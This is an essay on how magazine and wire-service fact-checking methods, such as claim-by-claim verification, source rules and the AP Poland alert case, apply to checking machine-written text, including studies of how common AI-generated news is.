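# What newsroom verification can teach the checking of machine-written text

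## How news is checked, and why machine-written text raises the same problem

Editorial fact-checking is a publication's verification of its own text before publishing it. American magazines made it a separate job in the 1920s. Newspapers and news agencies, which publish faster, relied more on the reporter's own care, on editors who queried whatever looked doubtful, and on printed corrections. At all of them, somebody has to answer for a text that somebody else wrote, and a thorough check often takes longer than the deadline allows.

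Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have spread this problem well beyond newsrooms. They produce a fluent page in seconds, and a wrong date or made-up quotation on it reads as smoothly as the rest. Anyone who wants to use the page can check it, trust the process that produced it, or take the risk. Editors have been making that choice under time pressure for about a century.

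### What fact-checkers do, and for whom

*The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism* (Borel, 2018), a survey of editors, reporters and checkers, distinguishes two kinds of fact-checking. Editorial fact-checking is in-house quality control before a story runs. Political fact-checking, done by sites such as PolitiFact and FactCheck.org, is public checking of what politicians and others have already said.

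Political fact-checking is more recent. In an interview for *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (Fabry, 2017), Lucas Graves, who studies political fact-checking, traced its roots to the 1980s. After the 1988 presidential race, many American journalists felt they had let deceptive campaign advertisements go unchallenged. FactCheck.org began full-time work in 2003.

A political fact-checker can choose which statements to examine. McIntosh (2025), chief fact-checker at The New Yorker, points out in *Trust is a fragile plant* that no outfit can check everything every politician says, and none wants to. An editorial checker has far less choice, because the magazine puts its name behind every sentence it publishes, dull or explosive. A person who must decide whether to rely on an AI-written document is in much the same position as the editorial checker. Neither Borel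 nor McIntosh draws this comparison, which is an inference from the similarity of the two jobs. Both write about journalism, and McIntosh discusses AI mainly as an unreliable research aid and a source of faked pictures and voices.

Newsrooms check stories in different ways. In the magazine model, a checker who did not report or edit the story verifies it line by line against the writer's source material. Borel argues that a writer and an editor who have spent weeks or months on a story may be too close to it to judge its sources well. Print magazines use this model, as do some digital outlets and podcasts that run long features.

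In the newspaper model, the reporter is responsible for the facts, and editors question what looks doubtful. Copy editors, who read mainly for style and grammar, may also check names, figures and places against written sources. Only the reporter is expected to check every claim.

A wire service, such as AP or Reuters, supplies stories to many other outlets. Those outlets can run the stories without reporting them again, so one mistake by the wire service can appear in many places. Borel left several large broadcasters, including ABC News and NBC News, out of the survey because they took so much of their science and health news from wire services.

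The magazine model is the exception, even in science journalism, where accuracy is a major concern. In Borel's survey, 34% of outlets assigned checking to designated fact-checkers and 15% to copy editors, while the rest left it to some combination of reporters and editors. About a third had no formal procedure, according to the summary by MIT's Knight Science Journalism Program, which ran the project.

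### Where checking departments came from

Newspapers worried about accuracy before the job of checker existed. In 1913 Ralph Pulitzer and Isaac White started a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play at the New York World. The bureau began its work after mistakes were printed, handling complaints and keeping a tally of who made the errors to catch repeat offenders.

Time magazine, which first appeared in 1923, hired people to find mistakes before publication. Nancy Ford joined that year as a secretarial assistant and at first clipped newspaper articles for the writers. Her job soon grew to include verifying names, dates and basic facts in finished articles, often by telephoning the New York Public Library. Time had three such researchers by the end of the year, and in 1938 it advertised that it had expanded its "researchers and fact-checkers from ten to twenty-two". This account comes from Fabry,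 who wrote it for Time using the magazine's own archives and concedes that the absolute first instance of anything is hard to establish. The Columbia Journalism Review, an outside source, also credits Time's research process with setting the standard for American magazines.

The New Yorker, founded in 1925, has the more famous department. The usual account traces it to a 1927 profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay, which, among other errors, described her father, a schoolteacher, as a stevedore. McIntosh writes that the embarrassment led Harold Ross, the founding editor, to set up a checking department. The Columbia Journalism Review mentions a stronger incentive, a threat by Millay's mother to sue for libel. Fabry, relying on Ben Yagoda's history of the magazine, says only that rigorous checking followed the profile.

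### Five terms

An invented sentence can help define the terms: "The Harwick town council voted 7–2 on Tuesday to close the Mill Road library, which opened in 1931." Suppose the vote was actually 6–3, the library opened in 1913, and everything else is correct.

- A *claim* is the smallest statement in a text that can be true or false by itself. "The vote was 7–2" is one claim in the Harwick sentence, and "the library opened in 1931" is another.
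- The *miss rate* is the share of false claims that a checker lets through. A checker who corrects the tally but passes the year has missed one false claim out of two, a miss rate of 50%.
- A *false alarm* is a true claim that a checker flags as false, such as "Tuesday", if the checker consulted the agenda of the wrong meeting.
- *Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from: notes, recordings, documents or retrieved pages. For the tally, it might be the town clerk's minutes.
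- *Scalable oversight*, a term from AI safety research, means methods for supervising AI output that people cannot fully check themselves. If a program wrote a Harwick sentence for every council in the country every night, an editor might have a second program compare each tally with the minutes, and read only the mismatches.

Miss rate and false alarms have to be read together. A checker who flags every claim misses nothing and is no help to anyone.

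Provenance is the oldest of these ideas in practice, if not in name. By 1927 Time's checkers were marking each word with a coloured dot to show whether it was backed by a reference work, a newspaper or only the author's say-so. A model that answers from its training alone provides no such record. An AI system that searches the web and lists the pages it used does provide one, though somebody still has to confirm that the pages support the text.

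### How much published news is machine-written

The broadest count of AI use in news comes from Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025, and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that judges from patterns in the wording whether AI wrote a text. Pangram labelled 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine passages, a total of 9.1%. The "mixed" label does not show what the machine contributed, which could be anything from a polished paragraph to half the story.

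This figure depends on the detector's accuracy, and employees of Pangram's maker are among the co-authors. Russell and colleagues tested Pangram on 5,029 opinion articles that three national papers published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had barely appeared, and it flagged five. If that error rate of 0.1% also holds for local news, false positives would explain fewer than 200 of the 17,059 articles flagged in the main sample. However, GPTZero, a rival detector, agreed with 98.4% of Pangram's "human" labels but with only 78.4% of its "AI" labels. Russell and colleagues attribute the gap to the two programs' different handling of mixed text. "Roughly 9%" is a fair reading, but the split between fully and partly machine-written articles is less certain than the decimals suggest.

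The rate also varies with a newspaper's size. Pangram flagged 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. Russell and colleagues connect the heavier use with local outlets' limited resources. If they are right, machine-written text is most common where the fewest people are available to check it. Readers can seldom tell, as only seven authors disclosed any use of AI in a sample of 200 flagged articles from different newspapers. A manual review found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of 100 AI-labelled articles and in five of 100 human-labelled ones.

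No count of the same breadth exists yet for 2026. AI News Audit (2025), the website on which the same team tracks the newspapers, added articles up to 12 June 2026 and re-scored the whole collection with a newer version of Pangram, but its announcement of the update gave no new overall share. Two smaller samples give some idea of the direction:

- Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested AI detectors on 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026. Pangram labelled 188 of them AI and 812 human. They assembled the set to compare detectors, it covers two days, and it mixes opinion with news, so 18.8% is no proof that the share has doubled.
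- The news site Semafor ran Pangram over a month of guest columns in The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and The New York Times, as beSpacific's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) relates. Of 310 columns, ten came out as at least 80% AI, and another 40 pieces as partly AI-generated. In the summer of 2025 Russell and colleagues had flagged about 4.5% of opinion pieces at the same three papers, but they counted staff columnists too, who hardly use AI.

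Rates elsewhere may be quite different. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026) estimates that AI rewrote or revised about 2.5% of a sample of Turkish news items from 2023 to January 2026, but it uses a different detector, and its average includes years when few newsrooms had AI tools.

The web contains more machine-written text than newspapers do, though estimates vary with what researchers count. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages in many languages, corrected for their detectors' errors, and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. That share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026.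 They used a single detector and did not correct for its errors, and many of their pages were older than ChatGPT. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

The figure is higher for new articles alone. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the firm Graphite classed around half of new English-language web articles since early 2025 as primarily AI-generated. The figure for newspapers was far lower, at 9% in the summer of 2025. Editorial standards may have kept it down, or news may be harder to automate than the listicles Graphite also counted.

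Few people are available to check this much text carefully. When McIntosh wrote in March 2025, The New Yorker employed thirty people in fact-checking, almost all of them full-time, and with a few exceptions they check everything the magazine publishes. "It is labour, at scale, that produces accuracy," McIntosh writes. Pangram flagged about 183 articles a day in Russell and colleagues' sample. Thirty checkers would each have to check about six of these every day of the week, and their ordinary work includes contacting nearly everyone a story mentions. The sample also understates the number of such articles, since it left out most newspapers without an automatic feed and covered only one summer in one country.

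Thirty people can check one magazine closely because the magazine decides how much it publishes. Anyone with more text to check has to give something up, and there are four main approaches. A publisher can check every claim before publication and publish less. It can check the sources and procedures behind a text instead of each statement, as wire services do. It can publish quickly and correct mistakes afterwards. Or it can give some or all of the checking to other AI systems. The choice depends on how much text a checker can cover, how many errors get through, whether the checker catches material the writer invented, and who bears the consequences when a mistake reaches the reader.

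## Checking every claim before publication

A magazine checker takes a finished article apart and puts it back together, and lets nothing through just because it sounds right. Peter Canby, then head of The New Yorker's checking department, describes the work in roughly those terms in a 2002 lecture, *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*. The method is slow. At The Atlantic, a check takes a few hours for a very short article and can take months for a legally risky one, according to Yvonne Rolzhausen's *Word by Word, Line by Line* (2023). Some outlets therefore fully check only long, complex or legally sensitive pieces and leave the checking of breaking news to the reporter.

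Fact-checkers defend the effort partly because it provides an independent review. In *The Chicago Guide to Fact-Checking, Second Edition*, Borel argues that a third party should do the checking whenever possible. Borel also compares a fact-checker to a building inspector. A buyer wants someone else to look at the foundations even if the builder is honest and skilled.

McIntosh calls a full check "a kind of re-reporting" that lets the checker find out what each statement rests on. It may be personal experience, years of study, a half-remembered book or a third-hand rumour, and an editor who sees only the finished sentence cannot tell which. Checkers also telephone the people in a story before it appears. Canby compares these calls to controlled explosions, because an angry subject does less damage before publication than after.

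Even an article about fact-checking needs to be checked. When Zach Helfand wrote about The New Yorker's checking department for the magazine in 2025, the checkers found 79 errors in his piece.

### The procedure in order

The check starts when the writer and editor have nearly finished with the draft. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Fact-checking 101* advises the checker to read the whole story at least once before marking anything.

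On the next reading the checker underlines every statement of fact. *Is That a Fact?*, the bookseller Powell's excerpt from a checkers' manual, includes proper names, places, dates, distances, seasons and physical descriptions. Sara Lippincott, who checked for The New Yorker from 1966 to 1982, went further. John McPhee recalls in *CheckPoints* (2009) that she thought any word with "even a shred of fact clinging to it" needed scrutiny, and a tiny pencil tick if it passed. Some checkers also use colours. In *From Fact-Checking to Fiction*, the former New Yorker checker Austin Kelley describes marking passages from a key source in red, background facts in blue and quotations from other sources in green. A sentence that rested on two sources got two colours. Some AI checking programs begin with the same step, splitting a text into separate claims.

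The writer then hands over the material behind the story. Until the 1990s, New Yorker writers supplied books, clippings and telephone numbers but kept their notes. That changed after the psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued for libel over Janet Malcolm's 1983 profile of him, in which he alleged she had rearranged and even fabricated quotations. Malcolm won in 1994, and the magazine began asking for notes, tapes and transcripts. It considered making writers use tape recorders but decided against it, so the notes range from neatly typed to illegible. Some are written after the conversation because, Canby observes, sources often say the most important thing once the reporter has put the notebook away, and the reporter writes it down later in the car.

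These files also show how writers build scenes they never saw. Jonathan Blitzer, a former checker who spoke on the panel in Columbia Journalism Review's *How fact-checking and reporting mix* (2020), gives the example of a drug chase in Mexico, which a writer might reconstruct from a detail in a YouTube clip, part of an interview with an official and a photograph of the street. This is acceptable, but each fragment needs its own check.

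The checker compares each claim with its source. If McPhee cites a geological survey report, the checker reads the report to see whether McPhee understood it. If the novelist John le Carré writes that his father ran for Parliament in 1950, the checker makes sure it was not 1949 or 1951. In *When Fact-Checking Meant Something*, Susan Choi remembers sitting through a midday screening of *Showgirls* to confirm the dialogue a reviewer had quoted. Choi and her colleagues at The New Yorker in the 1990s called the certainty they sought "checking sure", and Choi found it very hard to reach.

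Checkers start with the work likely to take longest, rather than going from the first line to the last. People take longer to reach than documents, so the health journalists' guide recommends contacting them early and checking the easier facts while waiting for replies. Sweeping claims also belong near the start because they tend to fail when checked, and the writer will need time to rewrite if the argument depends on one. The amount of corroboration a claim needs depends on the stakes. McIntosh contrasts what a witness ate for breakfast with where the witness saw a crime.

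The checker also contacts nearly everyone the story mentions, including people who aren't quoted. For a 17,000-word article about an Iraqi SWAT team fighting to retake Mosul, two checkers called 42 people, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *The New Yorker's chief fact-checker on how to get things right* (2017). Some answered during combat and asked the checkers to call back later. Checkers also contact the people who appear in a memoir, because they have their own memories of the events.

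On these calls, a New Yorker checker goes over the substance of a quotation but never reads it out, because people who dislike how they sound tend to say they meant something else. Other publications do read quotations back. Canby wants both the call and the notes, since notes can be wrong and the checker cannot always reach the person. The call also gives the subject a chance to object, which strengthens the magazine's position if somebody sues.

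Checking is delicate because the checker has to go back over in minutes what the reporter may have spent months drawing out of a source. Choi recalls asking strangers unimportant questions to ease them towards hard subjects. Sometimes the checker gets no useful answer. Steve Bannon once replied to a checker's query with a blank email, but Canby still thinks it is important to ask.

Right before the story goes to press, the checker, writer, editor and head copy editor go through it page by page and discuss any remaining concerns. An editor can overrule a checker, and a careful checker records who made the decision.

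The magazine can handle a doubtful claim in several ways. If the evidence shows a mistake, the checker proposes a correction. If the evidence is good but incomplete, a hedge may be enough, and Kelley describes adding "may" or "perhaps" to such sentences. If the claim rests on one person's word, the magazine can attribute it to that person or print the conflicting accounts side by side. McIntosh would even keep a false statement that reveals something about the speaker, as long as the article rebuts it. The magazine typically cuts statements that nobody can verify.

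### "On author"

The New Yorker publishes some statements that nobody but the writer can verify. Its checkers call them "on author", meaning that only the writer vouches for them. Matthew Boudway, an editor at the magazine Commonweal, takes the phrase from McPhee, who uses it both for claims that are unverifiable in principle and for claims that The New Yorker has allowed to go unverified.

A writer's own sensations are the clearest example of a claim that is hard to document. Jiayang Fan, another former checker on the 2020 panel, once wrote that a sense of malaise had come over her during an interview. The checker asked whether she had documentation. There could hardly be any, so the magazine had to either take Fan's word or cut the line.

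Claims about other people's inner lives are harder to check. Boudway objects to a New Yorker profile of the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Larissa MacFarquhar wrote that Parfit lacked normal anti-social emotions such as envy and malice. It is unclear whether Parfit said so or MacFarquhar concluded it. Boudway would have reported Parfit's own statement and left readers to decide what sort of person says such a thing. McIntosh, speaking on the same panel as Fan, also singled out claims about people's thoughts as needing great care.

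A magazine that prints an "on author" claim relies on the writer's credibility. It can do so because the writer was there, can answer a follow-up question, and will suffer if the claim proves false. Dishonest writers can exploit this trust, as a star reporter at the German magazine Der Spiegel did by fabricating many stories despite the magazine's large research department.

### What a full check finds

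The most extreme check Canby could recall was of Lawrence Wright's 2011 article about the Church of Scientology and Paul Haggis, a film director who had left the church. Two checkers began work in August 2010, when Wright turned in the first draft. One of them stayed on the story full-time until it appeared in February, and by the end there were five, Wright told Nieman Storyboard. They sent the church 971 queries by Wright's count, which NPR's *The Church Of Scientology, Fact-Checked* (2011) repeats, though Canby later remembered 938.

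A query is a question, so the 971 queries measure the effort spent on checking, not the number of errors. The Dish's *Fact-Checking A Church* (2013) reports that the church's spokesman, Tommy Davis, produced a pie chart showing 59% of the queries as false. Wright found this bizarre, since a question is neither true nor false. Davis also came to the magazine's offices with four lawyers and 47 binders of supporting material for an eight-hour meeting. Canby thought replies such as "right" and "wrong" were not useful, but enough came out during the day to lead the checkers to new sources.

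The most important dispute concerned L. Ron Hubbard, Scientology's founder. Hubbard had said that he was blind and crippled at the end of the Second World War and had healed himself by methods that later became the basis of Scientology. Davis conceded at the meeting that if Hubbard had never been injured, Scientology was based on a lie. When the magazine pressed for proof, Davis eventually sent a discharge paper and photographs of medals. The magazine obtained Hubbard's full war records, some 900 pages, from the military archives. They held no evidence of a wound and included a very different discharge paper. The officer whose signature was on the church's copy did not appear in the rolls of navy officers, and two of the medals did not exist until after Hubbard had left active service.

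Both parts of this check were necessary. The church supplied its document because somebody asked for it in person, and the archive gave the magazine something to compare it with.

Calls can also turn up evidence the writer didn't have. In *Fact-Checkers Anonymous* (2026), Jasper Lo recalls checking Charles Bethea's investigation into a federal court district in Georgia that had no public defenders' office. One had existed briefly in the 1980s. According to rumour, the chief judge had made the head of the office sign a resignation letter before the office opened, so that the judge could close it whenever he liked. The judge was dead, and Bethea could not reach the lawyer who had supposedly signed the letter. Lo left the lawyer a voicemail describing Bethea's findings and how the article would portray him. The lawyer called back and confirmed the story.

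Sometimes a full check finds no errors. Canby and a colleague spent two months checking excerpts from *A Bright Shining Lie*, Neil Sheehan's book about the Vietnam War, working through 25 army-surplus filing cabinets at Sheehan's house. Canby says Sheehan never got anything wrong. The contrast with Helfand's 79 errors is a reason for caution with such totals, which depend on how many mistakes the writer made and leave out any the checkers missed.

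### Checking a machine-written paragraph

The procedure assumes a writer with a memory and a box of notes. To see what happens without one, suppose that a language model has written the following about the invented library in Harwick:

> When the Mill Road library closed on Friday, about forty residents stood outside in the rain. Margaret Doyle, 71, who had borrowed books there since 1962, called the decision "a slap in the face." Borrowing had fallen by a third since 2019, according to council figures. Inside, the rooms smelled of floor polish, and the mood was quietly resigned.

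A checker would find at least eleven claims in these 61 words.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The library closed on Friday | The council's closure notice | Records |
| About forty residents stood outside | Time-stamped photographs, or people who were there | Records or a person |
| It was raining | Weather data for that hour | Records |
| A library user is called Margaret Doyle | Doyle's own confirmation, with the spelling | A person |
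| Doyle is 71 | Doyle, or an official document | A person, usually |
| Doyle had borrowed books there since 1962 | Doyle, and old library registers if any survive | A person, usually |
| Doyle called the decision "a slap in the face" | A recording or notes, then a call to Doyle | Both |
| Borrowing had fallen by a third since 2019 | Annual lending figures | Records |
| The figures are the council's | The council's own publication | Records |
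| The rooms smelled of floor polish | Somebody who was inside | On author |
| The mood was one of quiet resignation | Somebody who was inside, and that person's judgement | On author |

The checker would also compare the claims with one another. Doyle's age is consistent, since a woman of 71 in 2026 would have been about seven in 1962. The mood is less consistent, because "a slap in the face" is an angry remark, and the checker would ask how it fits with quiet resignation.

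If a human reporter had written the detail about floor polish, checking it would take ten seconds. The checker would ask whether the reporter had gone inside the library and, if the answer was yes, let the detail through "on author." A language model has never been inside a library, and asking it would produce more generated text, with no memory of a smell behind it. If the detail came from a web page that the program retrieved, the writer of that page vouches for it. If it came from notes that somebody typed into the program, that person is the author to ask. If it came from neither, nobody can vouch for it and the checker should cut it. McPhee and Boudway had human writers in mind when they wrote about the label, so applying it to machines is an inference from how it works.

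The quotation matters more than the smell because it attributes words to an identifiable woman. The model's text comes with no interview notes to check. If Doyle exists, a call to her may settle whether she said it, but a checker who cannot find her has to cut the quotation.

In a similar case in print in 2026, Steve Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth*, about how AI warps people's sense of reality, contained more than half a dozen made-up or misattributed quotations, according to Kate Knibbs's *We Asked the Future of Truth Author to Explain How He Used AI* (2026). Rosenbaum admitted to "a handful" that were "improperly attributed or synthetic". Book publishers do not employ fact-checkers and leave the job to the author, according to Nieman Storyboard's *How to work with fact checkers* (2025). A checker who telephoned the people in the book would have had a good chance of finding these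 quotations.

### True details in a misleading story

Even if every claim about the library is verified, including the fall in borrowing, the paragraph could still mislead readers. If the council had halved the opening hours in 2020, that cut would have caused the fall, and readers who weren't told about it would wrongly conclude that Harwick had lost interest in its library.

In *The Rise and Fall of Facts* (2019), Colin Dickey argues that verifiable minutiae can become an end in themselves, and that a perfectly checked article can still be wrong in its assumptions or conclusions. One of Dickey's examples comes from a 1964 Harper's article by Otto Friedrich. A magazine was preparing a profile of Mohamed Naguib, then president of Egypt. The profile said he was so modest that his name was missing from a Middle Eastern *Who's Who* and that he had chosen not to live in the walled royal palace.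 The editor asked a checker in Cairo for the number of names in the directory and the height of the wall, though neither figure could show whether Naguib was modest. When no answer came, the editor rewrote the article without the figures. A week later the checker, having been arrested while measuring the wall, cabled from jail that it was fifteen feet high and that the directory had 38,522 names.

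In Dickey's other example, a Time checker asked the management consultant Peter Drucker what kind of dog he owned, and Drucker called his lame, half-blind beagle a "hunting dog". The writer of the profile changed this to a "ferocious German Shepherd". This is weaker evidence against the magazine model as The New Yorker practises it, because the writer invented the detail after the checker had asked. A page-by-page meeting on the final wording gives the checker a chance to catch such a change.

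Checkers reply that they test more than details. At The New Yorker they took on this wider role in the 1990s under Tina Brown, an editor who wanted timely stories. Articles of 8,000 to 12,000 words began to arrive on a Thursday for completion the following Wednesday. Editors had previously looked after logic, fairness and balance, but now they were too busy, and when something went wrong they asked the checkers why nobody had warned them. By 2017 Canby was calling "fact-based opinions" the harder part of the job. If an argument leaves out something essential, the checker brings it up. Kelley lists the questions that follow: how much evidence supports a claim, what objections somebody might raise, and what is worth printing. McIntosh goes further and treats presentation as part of the fact, because a writer can identify an event correctly and still describe it so badly that readers come away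 believing something false.

This is a good defense of The New Yorker, but Dickey's main point still holds that checking claims one at a time does not reveal a misleading whole. Somebody has to read the whole article for that separately, with no source to compare it against and no pencil tick to show that the reading is complete. Kelley admits that fact-checking is "no guarantor of fairness". A newsroom that copied the underlining but left out the arguments about framing would have the problem Dickey describes, and so would a program that tested each claim alone.

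### What records can settle, and what takes a telephone call

A checker can do a good deal without speaking to anyone. Underlining the claims requires only the text. Documents are enough to check most dates, published figures, spellings of public names, and quotations from books or films. If the writer kept recordings, the checker can compare spoken quotations with them.

A checker usually has to ask someone about private facts and events that left no document. The same is true of an accusation, because its target may have an answer that isn't in any files. Missing context is also easier to find by asking. A librarian in Harwick could explain the fall in borrowing in one sentence, whereas a checker with only the lending figures might never think to look up the opening hours.

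Other steps need the writer, who hands over the notes, explains at the closing meeting why a sentence reads as it does, and vouches for whatever is on author. When a language model has written the text, the checker can still consult the records and telephone the people in the story, but nobody can do these three things. An editor can fill part of the gap by asking a colleague to adopt the text and answer for it. That colleague can vouch only for what he or she has seen, heard or looked up, and would have to visit the Mill Road library to vouch for its smell.

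## Checking sources and procedures: the wire-service approach

A wire service publishes too many stories to telephone everyone mentioned in them. The Associated Press (AP) publishes 2,000 stories a day, according to the 2016 annual report that Poynter (2018) cites. If The New Yorker's thirty checkers worked eight-hour shifts on those stories, each story would get about seven minutes of one checker's time. AP and Reuters instead have rules about which sources a reporter may rely on and who must approve a story before it goes out. An editor who knows that a report came from the right kind of source, and that the right person approved it, can pass it on without repeating the reporting.

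The 2008 edition of the Reuters *Handbook of Journalism* sets out this system in detail. Its introduction favours guiding principles over rigid rules, but its instructions for editing desks specify character counts and time limits in minutes.

### Whom a reporter may believe

Reuters ranks its sources, from strongest to weakest:

1. a Reuters journalist or camera at the event;
2. a person whom the story identifies by name and position;
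3. an unnamed "authoritative" source, who has real authority over the matter, as a foreign minister has over foreign policy but perhaps not over finance;
4. an unnamed official source, such as a company spokesperson, within that person's field;
5. an unnamed source whom the story describes by type, such as a diplomatic or intelligence source, with access to reliable information.

A source ranks high on this list because it was close to the event or will take responsibility for the information, but a particular statement from it may still be false. Reuters concedes that a named source "may not be more reliable than an unnamed one", although the name gives the agency more protection if somebody challenges the story. When the source is anonymous, Reuters alone is responsible for what it prints. A later online edition, Reuters' *Standards & Values*, is less categorical. It calls Reuters journalists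 "generally" the best source on an event they witnessed, where the 2008 text had "always", and it drops the statement that anonymous sources are the weakest.

Unnamed sources have to meet extra conditions. They must know the facts first-hand or represent an authority that does, and Reuters normally wants two or three of them. A story with only one anonymous source needs approval from the reporter's immediate supervisor, who considers how reliable both the source and the reporter have been. The approval appears in the sign-off line on the copy, where the editing desk can see it. Desk editors may question the strength of a source but may not ask the reporter for the name. So that Reuters can keep up with its competitors, supervisors can delegate their approval in advance to experienced correspondents, who can then approve their own single-source stories.

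The Associated Press' *AP News Values and Principles* (2024) permits anonymous material only if it is vital information, not opinion or speculation, and the source will not provide it on any other terms. The source must also be reliable and in a position to know directly. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* adds that reporters should describe the source as specifically as they can and, where relevant, explain the source's motive for talking.

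Attribution lets readers judge some of this for themselves. Reuters reporters must give a source for every statement unless it is an established fact, clearly public information such as a court document, or something a Reuters journalist saw. They may not write "sources" when they have only one, or "reliable sources" at all, since Reuters would not quote an uninformed or unreliable source anyway. They must also credit facts taken from another news outlet. AP has the same policy. In a memo quoted in Journalism UK's *Associated Press to increase attribution to other news sites and sources*, senior editor Michael Oreskes adds that AP will name the other outlet in any later correction.

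### From alert to full story

Reuters publishes a major story in stages. It starts with an alert, a headline of up to 80 characters that normally includes its source, as in the handbook's example "POMPEY DEAD - SENATE SPOKESMAN". A newsbreak of two or three paragraphs should follow within five minutes, and if it hasn't arrived after ten, the desk will want an explanation. The first update, of about 200 words, adds reaction and background and is due within half an hour of the newsbreak. Later updates replace one another, but the alert and the newsbreak stay on customers' screens. Customers therefore first see the version with the least checking and context behind it.

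At Reuters, copy normally goes to an editing desk before it reaches customers. A "taster" reads each incoming story and decides how to use the desk's limited checking time. Clean, urgent items go out after a quick check for accuracy and fairness, longer ones go to a sub-editor, and the worst go back to the reporter. The sub-editor often reads a story two or three times, first for structure, then for facts, sources and legal dangers, and finally for spelling and arithmetic. Some bureaux may send urgent items straight to customers, but only after a second person has read them. Reporters can also flag any story that is legally risky or could damage Reuters' reputation, and the desk must then refer it to the editor in charge.

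A desk editor can catch many errors this way, such as millions that have become billions, percentages that don't add up to 100, and contentious claims with no source. The editor also sees the story with fresh eyes, but mostly compares the text with itself, with earlier copy and with the rules. A magazine checker would call the source and ask again, whereas a wire editor who has seen the supervisor's approval usually relies on it. The editor and supervisor therefore need to agree on what approval means.

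### The Poland alert

On 15 November 2022 an explosion killed two people in Poland, just over the border from Ukraine. Poland belongs to NATO, so a Russian attack on it might have drawn the whole alliance into the war. Semafor's *AP fired a reporter after a dangerous blunder* reconstructs what happened at AP from the staff's work messages on Slack.

At 1:32 pm New York time, the national security reporter James LaPorta wrote that a senior US intelligence official had told him Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. He added that Ron Nixon, an AP vice president, had vetted the official. Lisa Leff, an editor on the European desk, asked whether AP could send an alert or needed confirmation from another source "and/or Poland", as quoted in Fox News' *Pentagon says Russia bears 'ultimate responsibility' for missile that hit Poland*. "That call is above my pay grade," LaPorta replied. Leff asked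 for a story, but LaPorta was at a doctor's appointment and had already passed on everything he knew. Zeina Karam, the deputy European news editor, approved the alert after seeing that Nixon had vetted the source, and it went out at 1:41.

Nixon had approved the official as a source before but, according to people involved, knew nothing about this tip. AP requires approval each time, and the editors took "vetted" to mean he had approved the source for this story. The Washington Post's *Associated Press reporter fired over erroneous story on Russian attack* describes how the alert went to thousands of news outlets and others quickly repeated it. The next day AP replaced the story with a correction saying that the missiles were Russian-made and that Ukraine had most likely fired them to defend itself.

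AP had rules that should have stopped the alert. *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (Bauder, 2022), AP's own report, lists them. A manager who knows the source's identity must approve using the source, and the story must explain why the source is anonymous, which the first version did not. AP also wants a second source, except when an authoritative figure provides information so detailed that nobody could doubt its accuracy. LaPorta's tip was a sentence or two long. The Slack messages include a brief discussion of a second source but no sign that anybody looked for one.

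AP fired LaPorta, citing a pattern of behaviour as well as this incident, and did not expect to discipline the editors. Semafor's account makes that look harsh, since LaPorta had left the decision to the editors and they chose to publish. For anyone designing a checking procedure, the word "vetted" matters more than blame. It was a claim about the checking, and it got less scrutiny than the claim about the missiles, though one message to Nixon would have tested it. John Daniszewski, AP's standards editor, told staff afterwards that the rules can become "muddled" when anonymous material goes straight into a chat among people assembling a story.

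The two-source rule might not have been enough either. AP insiders told Semafor that they did not think the tip was deliberate misinformation, and it may have reflected what senior officials believed in the first minutes, so a second American official could have repeated the same mistake. Leff's other idea, asking Poland, would at least have brought in people with different evidence. A higher-ranking source, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was also wrong when he blamed Russia on the record in AP's updates that day. Anonymous officials gave AP the correct account. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) carried an updated AP story in which three of them described preliminary assessments that Ukrainian forces had fired at an incoming Russian missile.

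Attribution did little to protect readers. AP's alert reported that an official "says" Russian missiles had crossed the border, and an official had said so. A checker who compared that sentence with LaPorta's notes could have passed it as accurate without establishing what readers wanted to know, which was whether Russia had hit Poland.

### One tweet and two borrowed reports

In 2013 Reuters reported that kidnappers in Egypt's Sinai region were holding a relative of an Eritrean Olympian for a $44,000 ransom. Poynter found that the story was based on a single tweet from an unverified account and that no evidence for it ever emerged. Reuters already barred staff from using anything from the internet unless they could verify where it came from, but the story stayed on its website until 2018, when Poynter asked about it and editors decided it did not meet the agency's sourcing standards. A copy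 remained on a Yahoo site.

AP sent the Poland alert under extreme time pressure and in full public view, so it discovered the mistake within a day. Almost nobody had reason to recheck the kidnapping story. A newsroom that relies on procedures needs to reopen a few finished stories at random and check what each was based on, because the text may not show that someone broke the rules.

Reuters had a more public argument in 2009 about repeating other outlets' reports. On the anniversary of the 11 September attacks, CNN mistook a US Coast Guard training exercise for a gun battle, and Reuters repeated the report. The following month Reuters repeated a Sky News report that Abdelbaset al-Megrahi, the man convicted of the Lockerbie bombing, had died, which his lawyer corrected. Journalism UK's *Former employees raise concerns about Reuters' speed over accuracy slip-ups* describes a debate, hosted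 by Reuters' parent company, at which critics spoke. Joe Lelyveld, formerly of The New York Times, said that AP had had the "crazy idea of calling up the Coast Guard" before publishing. Colin Bickler, who had spent 28 years at Reuters, argued that news needs checking precisely because it can move markets.

Sean Maguire, then Reuters' editor for political and general news, defended the policy in a blog post that The Baron's *Top editor denies Reuters has abandoned accuracy for speed* (2009) quotes at length. Under the policy, Reuters repeats important stories from outlets that are normally reliable and well placed to know, names the outlet, and quickly checks the report. For example, CNN had a good record on American news, and Sky had followed the Lockerbie case closely. Maguire wrote that Reuters journalists turned down local media stories hundreds of times a day and were mostly right to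 do so. He added that the level of "echoed mistakes" had not risen under the policy, but he gave no count.

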